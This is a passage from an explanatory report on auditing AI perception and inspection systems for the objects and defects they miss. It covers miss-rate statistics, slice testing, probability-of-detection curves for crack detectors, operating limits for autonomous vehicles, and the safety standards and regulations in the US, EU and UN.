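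Li and Yang reply that the scores' dependence on the planner isn't necessarily a drawback. They recommend testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores that come from the same planner. This approach suits an audit of a single product, which aims to learn what that car would do. It works less well for comparing detectors from different companies. The auditor also has to recalculate the scores whenever the developer changes the planner.

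The score also doesn't help if the planner has a blind spot of its own. Uber's Tempe software ignored objects labelled "other" outside the car's path, so missing one of them would score as harmless.

Metrics that need no planner avoid some of these problems. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) check whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it really is. They combine this check with the standard nuScenes score. Across the detectors in their earlier simulations, the combined score correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for mean average precision. The simulated cars still needed a planner, so the correlations might differ with another one.

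### How many trials without a miss?

Once an auditor has decided which misses matter, the next step is to find out how rare they are. If a system misses an object with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

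If an auditor records no misses in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$ for large $n$. With any miss rate above the limit, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of recording at least one miss. So 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below about 1%.

When the system misses the object in $k$ of the trials, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

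$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

The left side is the chance of $k$ or fewer misses. The table gives the number of trials needed to support a detection rate with 95% confidence.

| Detection rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

An auditor who runs 59 trials without a miss can claim a miss rate below 5%, but a single miss in those trials raises the limit to about 7.8%.

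Passing a small test is weak evidence that misses are rare. If a car passes a track test once, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 95%. The street-obstacle detectors described earlier found all 25 fire hydrants in their test set, but at the same confidence level that result is compatible with missing one hydrant in nine.

The auditor has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose the auditor plans 59 trials but, after one miss, adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. A system with a true miss rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Leaving out a failed run because "the dummy wasn't quite straight" is worse, unless the auditor wrote down a rule for excluding such runs beforehand and applies it to successful runs too.

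The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 59 runs use the same dummy in the same coat, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector finds people in other clothes.

### Why 3,000 frames can count as 111 trials

Video seems to make large samples easy to collect. If a car records 30 frames of each of 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate.

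But frames of the same person are not independent trials, as the wheelchair example showed. If each encounter has $m$ frames, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{3{,}000}{1 + 29 \times 0.9} \approx 111 .$$

The upper limit is then about 2.7%, 27 times the first figure. Recording at a higher frame rate would hardly lower this limit, because the extra frames would be even more alike.

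The same problem can exaggerate a weakness. Kaul and colleagues describe a car that one detector missed for about 16 seconds. The dataset has ten labelled frames per second, so a frame-by-frame count would record this one car as about 160 misses.

An auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by counting each encounter as one trial. The system passes if it has a stable track before the car comes within stopping distance. With 100 encounters and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. Encounters can also be related, for example if the car passes the same road workers ten times in an afternoon, so the auditor should spread them over different people, places and days.

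### Slices that fail by chance

If an auditor tests 200 slices at the 5% level, and the detector does no worse on any of them than it does on average, the tests will still flag about ten by chance. One of the slice-discovery methods described earlier produced 3,666 candidate slices. Testing them all at the same level would give about 183 false discoveries even if the detector had no blind spots.

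The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of false discoveries. For each slice, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice were harmless. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. The auditor then flags all slices up to rank $k$. The table shows the five smallest p-values in a made-up audit of 200 slices, with $q$ set to 5%. None of the remaining slices meets its limit.

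| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.00125 | No |

The p-value at rank 3 is slightly above its limit, but the auditor still flags that slice because rank 4 meets the condition. On average, at most 5% of the flagged slices will be false discoveries. This holds if the tests are independent or have common kinds of positive dependence, which matters because slices such as "night" and "pedestrians at night" share many objects. The p-values must be calculated from encounters, not frames, or they will be far too small.

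A slice that isn't flagged after the correction may still be unsafe. If it contains only 20 people and the system misses 10% of people like them, the test has a 12% chance of showing no misses. In an audit, overlooking a blind spot usually does more harm than checking a false one, so a looser limit such as 20% makes sense for the first search. The auditor then has to confirm each flagged slice on fresh data.

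Fresh data are necessary because the auditor selected the slice for its bad result. If 200 slices of 50 people each all have a true miss rate of 5%, the worst slice will typically have seven or eight misses, or about 15%. The expected rate among 50 new people from that slice is still 5%. If the rate stays near 15% in a larger new sample, the weakness is probably real. The new recordings should come from other drives, because frames from the original drives could repeat the same chance effects of light or clothing.

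### From miss rate to risk

Knowing the miss rate in a condition doesn't tell an operator how often someone will get hurt. That also depends on how often the vehicle meets the condition and how often a miss there causes harm. If the vehicle meets condition $c$ at a rate of $E_c$ per kilometre, misses a share $m_c$ of the objects and injures someone in a share $h_c$ of the misses, the expected number of injuries per kilometre is

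$$\sum_c E_c\, m_c\, h_c .$$

The following figures are hypothetical.

| | Pedestrian on an unlit road | Person lying in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1 per 100 km | 1 per million km |
| Miss rate | 1% | 60% |
| Misses per 10 million km | 1,000 | 6 |
| Share of misses that injure someone | 0.1% | 50% |
| Injuries per 10 million km | 1 | 3 |

A developer who ranked the conditions by number of misses would start with unlit roads, although people lying in the road account for three times as many injuries. The injury shares are the hardest figures to obtain, which is one reason for the safety-weighted metrics above.

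An audit should report the miss rate and the exposure separately, because the miss rate stays useful when the vehicle moves to a new area but the exposure can change completely. A shuttle might meet a wheelchair user once a month on its current route and every few minutes after the operator extends the route to a hospital.

Low exposure across the fleet also doesn't reduce the risk to an individual in each encounter. In the earlier example, the system missed 40% of wheelchair users. A wheelchair user faces that miss rate every time they cross in front of one of these vehicles, however few wheelchair users the average vehicle meets.

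### What mileage alone can reveal

Developers often present the distance their vehicles have driven without a serious crash as evidence of safety. If a fleet drives $D$ kilometres without such a crash, the same reasoning as before gives an upper limit of about $3/D$ on the crash rate per kilometre. To support a rate below one injury per 10 million km, a fleet would have to drive 30 million km without injuring anyone, with no software changes that might affect the result.

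Driving more kilometres is an even less efficient way to find a particular blind spot. Given the figures in the table, a fleet that drives 200,000 km has an 82% chance of never encountering a person lying in the road. It would need to drive 3 million km for a 95% chance of at least one encounter, and 5 million km for a 95% chance of at least one miss. Three test-track runs with a mannequin would have a 94% chance of revealing the problem, provided that somebody thought to test for it and the system misses mannequins as often as it misses people, 60% of the time.

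Even frequent exposure to a situation doesn't reveal misses unless someone checks the detections, as with the mid-block crossings on Uber's Tempe route. If all of the roughly 50,000 trips there had ended without a collision, they would only have ruled out a collision rate above about one in 17,000 trips.

Driving is still the best way to measure exposure, and it can turn up conditions that nobody thought to test. The Good-Turing method gives a rough estimate of how much is still missing, based on the number of encounter types seen only once. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 encounters into types, and 12 types occur exactly once. Then about $12/10{,}000 = 0.12\%$ of future encounters will belong to a type that isn't yet on the list. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would have about 1.2 such encounters daily. The real figure could be higher, because the log leaves out any person whom the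 software missed and nobody noticed.

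## How are inspection systems audited for the defects they miss?

Inspection systems use cameras, X-rays and ultrasound to look for cracks, corrosion and surface flaws in aircraft parts, welds and bridges. Cracks are much rarer than pedestrians, so an auditor who waited for them to turn up in normal use might collect only a handful a year. Ground truth is also harder to get, because someone often has to destroy the part by cutting it open to learn how deep a crack goes. A miss also has a delayed effect, because the part goes back into service and the crack keeps growing.

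Auditors usually test inspection systems on specimens with known flaws, mainly to find the largest flaw a system can miss.

### Detection as a function of size

Large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones, so a single detection rate depends heavily on which crack sizes the auditor included in the test. Inspection engineers instead report the probability of detection (POD) as a function of flaw size. The standard guidance is the US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), written for engines, airframes and ground vehicles. It describes the aim of a test as finding "the largest crack the system can miss".

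In the simplest kind of test, the auditor records a hit or a miss for each known flaw. If $p$ is the probability of detecting a flaw of size $a$, the usual model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln a .$$

The left side is the log-odds of detection. Software finds the values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. Because cracks of every size contribute to the fitted curve, the auditor doesn't need a separate run of 29 hits, as calculated earlier, for each crack size.

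The size that the system finds 90% of the time is called $a_{90}$. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, so

$$a_{90} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln 9 - \beta_0}{\beta_1}\right).$$

In an invented example, a camera system detects a defect of size $a$ millimetres with log-odds of $-3 + 4\ln a$. Its $a_{90}$, the size it detects with 90% probability, is $e^{(2.2+3)/4}$, or about 3.7 mm.

This is a best estimate, and in about half of such tests it will be below the true value. Auditors therefore also report $a_{90/95}$, the upper 95% confidence limit on $a_{90}$. If many auditors repeated the test with new specimens, about 95% would get an $a_{90/95}$ above the true $a_{90}$. To calculate it, the software computes the curves for other values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, keeps every curve reasonably compatible with the data, and takes the largest $a_{90}$ among them.

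The auditor should choose the model's form before the test. In one of the handbook's examples, $a_{90/95}$ is 5.0 mm if the model uses size and 5.3 mm if it uses its logarithm. The handbook warns against trying several models and reporting the smallest result. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) gives a step-by-step procedure and minimum requirements for checking the curve.

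### A blind spot that depends on the lighting

Suppose the 3.7 mm in the invented example applies to cracks that run across the direction of the light, where one edge casts a shadow. Cracks parallel to the light cast hardly any shadow. Their log-odds are $-5 + 4\ln a$, which gives an $a_{90}$ of about 6.0 mm. The last column of the table gives the overall rate if a tenth of all cracks are parallel.

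| Crack size | Across the light | Parallel to the light | All cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 44% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 mm | 93% | 63% | 90% |
| 6 mm | 98% | 90% | 98% |

An auditor who pooled the results would report an $a_{90}$ of about 4.0 mm, but the system misses 37% of the parallel cracks at that size. On a production line with a fixed lamp, the system could miss a larger share of cracks than expected from the pooled figure, because a manufacturing process may tend to produce cracks that run the same way.

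A real case in the handbook shows how badly pooling can mislead. Inspections of four different disks were combined into one curve, with an $a_{90}$ of 1.5 mm. Treating the data as a single set gives an $a_{90/95}$ of 3.4 mm, while allowing for differences between the disks raises it to 20 mm and leaves $a_{90}$ unchanged. An operator about to inspect a fifth disk needs the larger figure, because the smaller one describes how precisely the average is known.

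### Choosing the specimens

For a hit-or-miss test, the handbook recommends at least 60 flawed sites, preferably 120, and at least three times as many sites without flaws, to measure false alarms and discourage guessing. Most of the flaws should be in the range where the curve rises, because cracks that everyone finds are little help in estimating the detection limit. Test sets tend to contain too many large cracks because small ones are difficult to make.

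The specimens should match real parts in shape, material and surface finish. The auditor should choose inspectors at random from those who do the job and must prevent them from becoming familiar with the specimens. For an AI system, this means keeping images of the specimens out of the training data.

Artificial flaws are a persistent problem because they may not resemble real ones. Manufacturers can cut a neat notch with an electric spark, but a real fatigue crack may be tight, crooked and partly filled with dirt. The handbook accepts notches for checking that a scan covers the whole part, but not for measuring how well the system responds to fatigue cracks. Dirt also affects human inspectors. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, an eye-tracking study of people inspecting aircraft engine blades, found that only the blade's cleanliness and the type of defect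 significantly affected accuracy. The inspectors' expertise and experience had no significant effect.

Simulation can produce a wider variety of defects than a workshop can. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) generated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks that varied in depth, width and position. Five inspectors examined the whole set twice, about a week apart.

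Differences between the cracks accounted for about 91% of the variation in the depth needed for detection, and differences between inspectors for about 7%. A crack that was obvious in a thin part of the weld could be invisible in a thick part. Turning a very tight crack a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can eliminate its signal.

A second inspection helps less than it would if misses were independent. An inspector finds about half of the cracks that are 33 microns deep, so two independent inspections would both miss 25% of them. The published estimates imply that the same inspector would miss about 47% both times, and that two different inspectors would both miss about 43%. The misses are systematic, and most of them come from the crack and the X-ray set-up, which stay the same when a different inspector looks.

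The results probably overstate how well real inspections detect flaws. Xia and colleagues simulated open cracks with simple notch-like shapes, chosen to resemble notches made in workshops. They also fixed the image contrast after finding that inspectors who adjusted it themselves missed far more flaws, and they excluded the earlier results. This was reasonable for comparing inspectors, but the reported probability of detection applies only where an employer fixes the contrast in the same way.

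### An AI crack detector for steel bridges

Few studies report the probability of detection (POD) for an AI system. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) report it in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*. They trained a neural network on photographs from routine bridge inspections and tested it on 239 other photographs in which an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel.

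One bridge crack detector used a confidence threshold of 0.01, because a person can easily dismiss a false alarm, while a missed crack may endanger the bridge. At that threshold, the network missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in about 20% of the images.

They compared its POD curve with two existing curves for human inspectors. One comes from a 2019 study by Campbell and others, in which inspectors worked at about arm's length. The other comes from a guideline by the classification society DNV GL, based partly on expert opinion. The percentages and $a_{90}$ values below follow from the three published equations.

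| Crack length | AI system | Inspectors (Campbell) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 66% | 47% | 36% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | Over 99% | 88% |
| $a_{90}$ | 117 mm | 139 mm | 372 mm |

The AI system did better than Campbell's inspectors on short cracks and worse on long ones. But Campbell's study included no cracks longer than 137 mm, so the figure for 300 mm is an extrapolation.

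This comparison favours the AI system in several ways. Human inspectors had already found every crack in the test, so cracks that people overlook are missing from the ground truth. Someone had also pointed a camera at each crack, whereas Campbell's inspectors had to search for theirs. The inspectors' marks were visible in the photographs, and the network may have learned that cracks tend to appear near them. An auditor could check this by erasing the marks and running the test again.

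All 239 images contain a crack, so they don't show how often the system would raise a false alarm on sound steel. If that rate were also 20%, a drone survey with 5,000 images and ten cracks would give an inspector about 1,000 images to check, nine of them with a real crack.

The pooled curve also hides a weakness at low resolution. Kompanets and colleagues fitted separate curves for images with different numbers of pixels per millimetre of steel.

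| Pixels per mm | Detection of a 50 mm crack | $a_{90}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 44% | Over 10 m |
| 1–2 | 71% | 274 mm |
| 2–4 | 78% | 150 mm |
| 4–30 | 85% | 69 mm |

An $a_{90}$ of over 10 m means the system in practice never becomes reliable at the lowest resolution. To get enough images for each group, the researchers added reduced copies of the same photographs, so the groups are not independent and the exact figures are uncertain. A second model, which treats resolution as a continuous variable, gives an $a_{90}$ of only about 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre, the middle of the highest-resolution group. Resolution makes a large difference in both models.

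An operator can control resolution by flying closer. If each pixel covers an angle $\theta$ and the camera is at distance $d$, the resolution is

$$r = \frac{1}{\theta d} .$$

For one camera in the study, $\theta$ is 0.000125 radians, so a drone has to come within about 2.7 m to get 3 pixels per millimetre. Kompanets and colleagues conclude that their system beats conventional inspection for all crack lengths at roughly this resolution, but their own simulations don't fully support that. For bridges with mostly long cracks, averaging 372 mm, the system missed 4% to 5% of the total crack length at 3 pixels per millimetre, compared with 0.3% to 2.4% under Campbell's curve.

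In one case study, a crack detector scored about 90% accuracy on images of concrete bridges but labelled most surface irregularities as cracks. Accuracy includes correct decisions about sound concrete, so a system can score well where cracks are rare and still be of little use. A detector trained on clean benchmark images may never have learned to ignore the stains, joints and rough patches on a working bridge.

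Other AI inspection studies use scores that are less informative about safety. Tunukovic et al. (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, combined several AI models to find 36 manufactured defects in ultrasonic scans. This raised the F1 score by up to 17.2% over a single model. F1 combines detection rate and precision, but it doesn't show how large a missed defect can be. The test also had fewer defects than the 40 that the Department of Defense recommends even for systems that measure signal strength.

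### From a POD curve to an inspection interval

To decide how often to inspect a part, engineers commonly assume the last inspection missed a crack and calculate how long that crack would take to become dangerous. They often use $a_{90/95}$ as the crack's starting size.

In the lighting example, suppose a crack becomes dangerous at 12 mm and doubles in size every 2,000 flights. The pooled $a_{90}$, used here for simplicity, is 4.0 mm, which leaves about 3,200 flights before the crack becomes dangerous. An operator who wants two chances to find it would inspect every 1,600 flights. But a parallel crack reaches 90% detection only at 6.0 mm, which leaves 2,000 flights. With inspections every 1,600 flights, it may be inspected only once between 6.0 mm and 12 mm. Two chances would require an inspection every 1,000 flights.

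A crack that is hard to see under a fixed lamp will probably be missed again at the next inspection. Taking a second photograph with the light turned by 90° would probably help more than inspecting more often.

### When the software marks the image

An operator can also respond to a weak POD by having a person read the images as well. As with two sensors, this works best when the person and the software miss different things. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, an expert reviewed decisions on 33,819 security-screening images. Human inspectors missed 9.7% of the images that should have been rejected, and the software missed 3.9%, but no image was missed by both. The software raised false alarms on about 20% of the harmless images, and the inspectors on 5%. The study concerned contraband, and the expert may also have overlooked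 some items, so the result is only suggestive for cracks.

The benefit depends on the inspector still reading the whole image. Suppose software finds 90% of cracks, and an inspector working alone finds 80%. If their misses are independent, together they find 98%. If the inspector looks only at the places the software has marked, and confirms 95% of the real cracks there, the detection rate falls to about 86%, which is lower than the software's rate alone.

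This is plausible because people looking at an image tend to move their gaze between its distinctive features, and a coloured box is very distinctive. Xia and colleagues used a moving mask that uncovered one small region at a time, so their inspectors had to look everywhere. Frequent false alarms can cause the opposite problem, since an inspector who has dismissed a hundred marks in a row may dismiss the next one without looking closely.

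Software can help inspectors find many more cracks. Kompanets and colleagues cite a small study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with software and 60% without it. But the overall figure doesn't show whether the inspector found the cracks that the software failed to mark, which are the ones the inspector is there to catch.

An auditor can test whether the software's marks make inspectors less careful by giving one group of inspectors a set of images with the marks and another group the same images without them. The set has to include plenty of cracks that the software misses. If inspectors find 80% of those cracks without the marks and 50% with them, the marks are making inspectors less careful. The operator could then require inspectors to record their own findings before the marks appear, and repeat the test to see whether the gap closes.

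## How do audit results decide where a system may operate?

Inspection engineers set the time between inspections based on the size of the flaws a system can miss. A vehicle or mobile robot has to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people, so that distance limits its speed.

### From detection distance to speed

The speed formula for the provable lidar detector works for any detector if an auditor has measured its reliable detection distance $D$. If the brakes act after 0.5 seconds and slow the vehicle at 6 m/s², reliable detection at 40 m allows a speed of about 69 km/h, and reliable detection at 20 m allows about 46 km/h.

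The auditor also needs to quantify "reliable", and might, for example, define $D$ as the distance by which the system has a stable track in 99% of encounters. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence requires 299 encounters without a failure in each slice. The results for a hypothetical shuttle might look like this.

| Slice | Reliable detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 60 m | 86 km/h |
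| Adult in dark clothes on an unlit road | 40 m | 69 km/h |
| Wheelchair user on an unlit road | 20 m | 46 km/h |

On an unlit road where it may meet a wheelchair user, the shuttle should go no faster than 46 km/h. If the developer assumed that the shuttle starts tracking everyone at 40 m, it would travel at 69 km/h. It would then start tracking the wheelchair user at 20 m and hit them at about 56 km/h.

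Distance errors, wet roads and obstructed views lower the limit further. Bansal and colleagues point out that overestimating the distance to an obstacle invalidates every safety decision based on that distance, whereas underestimating it only makes the system drive worse. The auditor should therefore subtract the largest overestimate from $D$. If the shuttle can place a person 2 m too far away, $D$ falls from 20 m to 18 m and the limit drops to 43 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s², the limit for 20 m is only 34 km/h. If parked vans hide people until they are 10 m away, the limit is 30 km/h on a dry road, however good the detector is.

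A regulator could also start from the size of the objects a vehicle must detect. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a standard that requires a vehicle to detect everything at least 10 cm high, paired with a road rule that every vehicle and structure be taller than that. The lidar's properties then determine how far away the vehicle can detect these objects, and its brakes determine how fast it may travel. This works only for a detector with proven limits, which neural networks don't have.

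Driving slowly prevents a collision only if the system eventually detects the object. The system in the earlier example never detects four in ten wheelchair users, so there is no detection distance to put into the formula for them. A lower speed would only make a collision with them less severe.

### Limits other than speed

| Limit | When it suits the blind spot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
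| Excluded weather | The misses occur in fog, spray or snow | The system recognizes the weather too late |
| Excluded hours | The misses occur in darkness or low sun | A tunnel is dark at noon |
| Excluded roads or areas | The misses involve objects found mainly in certain places | The objects turn up elsewhere |
| Human supervisor | The hazard develops slowly enough for a person to react | The person stops watching |
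| Added sensor | The weakness affects one kind of sensor | The new sensor shares the weakness, or fusion discards its detections |
| No release | No other limit brings the risk down far enough | A competitor or an older version may do worse |

Limits on operating hours are the easiest to enforce, since software can calculate sunset and the sun's height for any date and place. Weather limits are harder to enforce because the system has to detect when its own performance has degraded.

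Excluding an area can be unfair as well as unreliable. An operator could keep the shuttle away from a hospital so that it encounters fewer wheelchair users. That would withhold the service from people who may need it most.

A written limit has little effect if the software lets people ignore it, as Autopilot did in Delray Beach. An auditor should therefore test whether the software enforces the limit, as well as testing the detector, for example by trying to start the system outside its operational design domain (ODD).

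Human supervision is often the weakest choice for a perception problem because the supervisor has to notice that the system has missed an object, usually without an alert. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone during the few seconds she had to act.

### Failures without a fault

ISO 21448 gives developers a method for deciding which of these limits they need. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the hazards that remain when every part works as designed. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies in the specification or the performance. A triggering condition is anything in the scene that makes an insufficiency lead to dangerous behaviour.

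In Tempe, the specification was insufficient because Uber's software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the triggering condition was a person who crossed there. For the cars that drove into a dummy wearing reflective strips, the strips were the triggering condition, but outsiders can't tell which insufficiency they triggered. The remedy depends on the insufficiency, since more training data would not have given Uber's software the missing goal.

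The standard then sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A road worker crosses in reflective strips, and tests show that the car does not stop |
| Unknown | Someone crosses in an unusual costume that nobody tested, and the car stops | Someone crosses with an object that nobody tested, and the car does not stop |

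The developer has to shrink both the "known and unsafe" and "unknown and unsafe" areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Searching for slices moves unsafe scenarios from unknown to known. The developer can then make them safe with a repair or restrict the vehicle's operation to avoid them. The Good-Turing calculation roughly estimates the size of the unknown areas, but it can't separate the safe scenarios from the unsafe ones.

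Under ISO 21448, the developer rather than the standard sets the acceptable level of risk, and the developer has to justify it. A vehicle could meet a limit of one injury per 10 million km while missing 40% of the wheelchair users on its route, if it encountered few of them. An auditor should therefore check that the developer has also set limits for individual slices, such as wheelchair users.

### What a safety case has to argue

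A developer who has finished this work still has to convince someone else. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes how to do so with a safety case. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. A safety case makes claims, supports each with an argument, and backs the argument with evidence. For the shuttle at night, the claims might include these:

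- The shuttle has a stable track of every kind of pedestrian on its route by the time they are 20 m away.
- It can stop from 46 km/h within 20 m on this road surface.
- It recognizes fog early enough to slow down.
- The operator will find out if any of these claims stops being true.

UL 4600 lists many topics, including perception and machine learning, that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass mark for detection and prescribes no particular tests. One of its more useful requirements is that the developer choose measurements that would reveal a false safety claim once the vehicle is in service, such as the number of pedestrians first tracked at less than 20 m.

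The standard also calls for an independent assessor, who examines the argument but need not repeat the tests, so the wording of the claims matters. A detection rate of 97.2% appears to support the claim "The shuttle detects pedestrians reliably" well, and an assessor who doesn't ask for results by slice could accept it. The claim that the shuttle detects "every kind of pedestrian" is much harder to support, because the developer must list the kinds and show evidence for each.

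ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for the neural network that the older car standards lack. Engineers can trace a requirement for conventional software to the lines of code that meet it, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data, so ISO/PAS 8800 treats the dataset as a safety-related part with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. For the shuttle, a requirement might specify how many wheelchair users the training set must include at night, and that the test set must come from different streets. The document also covers the safety argument for the network and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

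Data requirements can reveal a shortage before anyone trains a detector, but they can't show that the detector learned what the data contained. Dustbins were plentiful in the street-obstacle collection described earlier, yet all six detectors missed about a third of them.

### Who can say no to a road vehicle

Whether a developer needs permission to operate depends on the country, regardless of how many of these standards the developer follows.

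In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which yet covers an automated driving system's perception. A driverless car with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal approval. A car without a steering wheel and pedals may need an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, according to a Reuters report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy (2026). Tesla instead concluded that some standards didn't apply to its Cybercab. NHTSA's inquiry concerns that reasoning, not whether the car detects pedestrians.

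States can demand more than the federal government does. California requires a permit for driverless operation, which allowed it to suspend Cruise. The federal government usually gets perception evidence only after crashes, through requests like the one NHTSA sent to Tesla about glare and fog.

NHTSA wants to add tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency plans to identify and measure "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. The work is still at an early stage. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research on choosing test scenarios and on independent "ground-truth trip recorders". Such a recorder could show what was around a vehicle without relying on the developer's sensors, which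 would help the agency find objects missing from the ground truth.

The European Union requires approval before sale. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a national approval authority and its technical service examine the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management and test the vehicle. The European Commission explains in the regulation's recitals that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. The authority can refuse approval, and member states still decide where approved vehicles may drive.

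The EU also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The European Commission had planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but in March 2026 it lifted the cap only for automated valet parking, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). In the recitals, the Commission justifies this choice by citing the technology's availability and new rules on steering and braking. Valet parking is also an easy case for perception, since the car can drive slowly in a mapped garage. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* adds that the requirements cover how cars interact with equipment in the garage, which could include sensors that detect what the car's own sensors can't.

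### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind it, expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and those countries will accept one another's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, China and Canada voted for a version under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. That version has no direct force in US law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global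 Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and gives notice if it finds that it can't adopt it.

The regulation contains few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The authority also judges whether the test environments, including simulators, are suitable, and may require demonstrations or more tests, according to Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

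| | United States | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines perception evidence | Nobody at federal level before sale; NHTSA in an investigation; some states | National approval authority and its technical service | The authority that grants the approval |
| What the tests cover | Federal standards, none of which covers automated perception | Traffic scenarios for each use | Scenarios in the safety case, plus any the authority adds |
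| What authorities can refuse | An exemption or a state permit; NHTSA can also order a recall | Approval | Approval, by the authority that receives the application |

An auditor's list of weak slices has the most influence where an authority reads the safety case before approval, but the UN regulation leaves a lot to that authority's skill. The system has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, with no single approach presumed better. A manufacturer could compare average crash rates, which can hide a blind spot. It could also check, scenario by scenario, whether a careful driver would have seen the person, which would count against a detector that misses four in ten wheelchair users, since a careful driver would rarely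 miss that many.

Mutual recognition makes gaps in a review more serious, because one authority's review can give a system access to dozens of markets. An authority in a country with little snow, for example, may not think to ask for detection rates in snow.

Software updates pose a similar problem, because an update can raise the overall detection rate and still make a blind spot worse, as in the wheelchair example. In October 2026 the Netherlands submitted a paper to a UN group on AI, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that presents a lifecycle-based system as a way to avoid re-approving every model update. There is a good case for avoiding re-approval, since it would delay repairs as well as mistakes. But manufacturers should at least have to repeat the tests on known weak slices before each release and show the results to the authority.

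### Machines that work around people

Warehouse trucks and mobile robots usually rely on a safety laser scanner to avoid hitting people. This lidar sweeps a horizontal plane near the floor and stops the machine when something enters a protective field in front of it. The field has to be at least as long as the stopping distance. A truck that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² to keep its load steady needs a field at least 1.5 m long. If racking hides people until they are 1 m away, the site has to slow the truck to about 1.1 m/s there.

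ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two cylinders to test whether a truck detects people. One is 200 mm across and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path, roughly like a body on the floor. The other is 70 mm across and 400 mm high and stands upright like a lower leg. IEC 61496 covers the protective devices themselves, and its part on laser scanners includes tests with targets that reflect only about 2% of the light.

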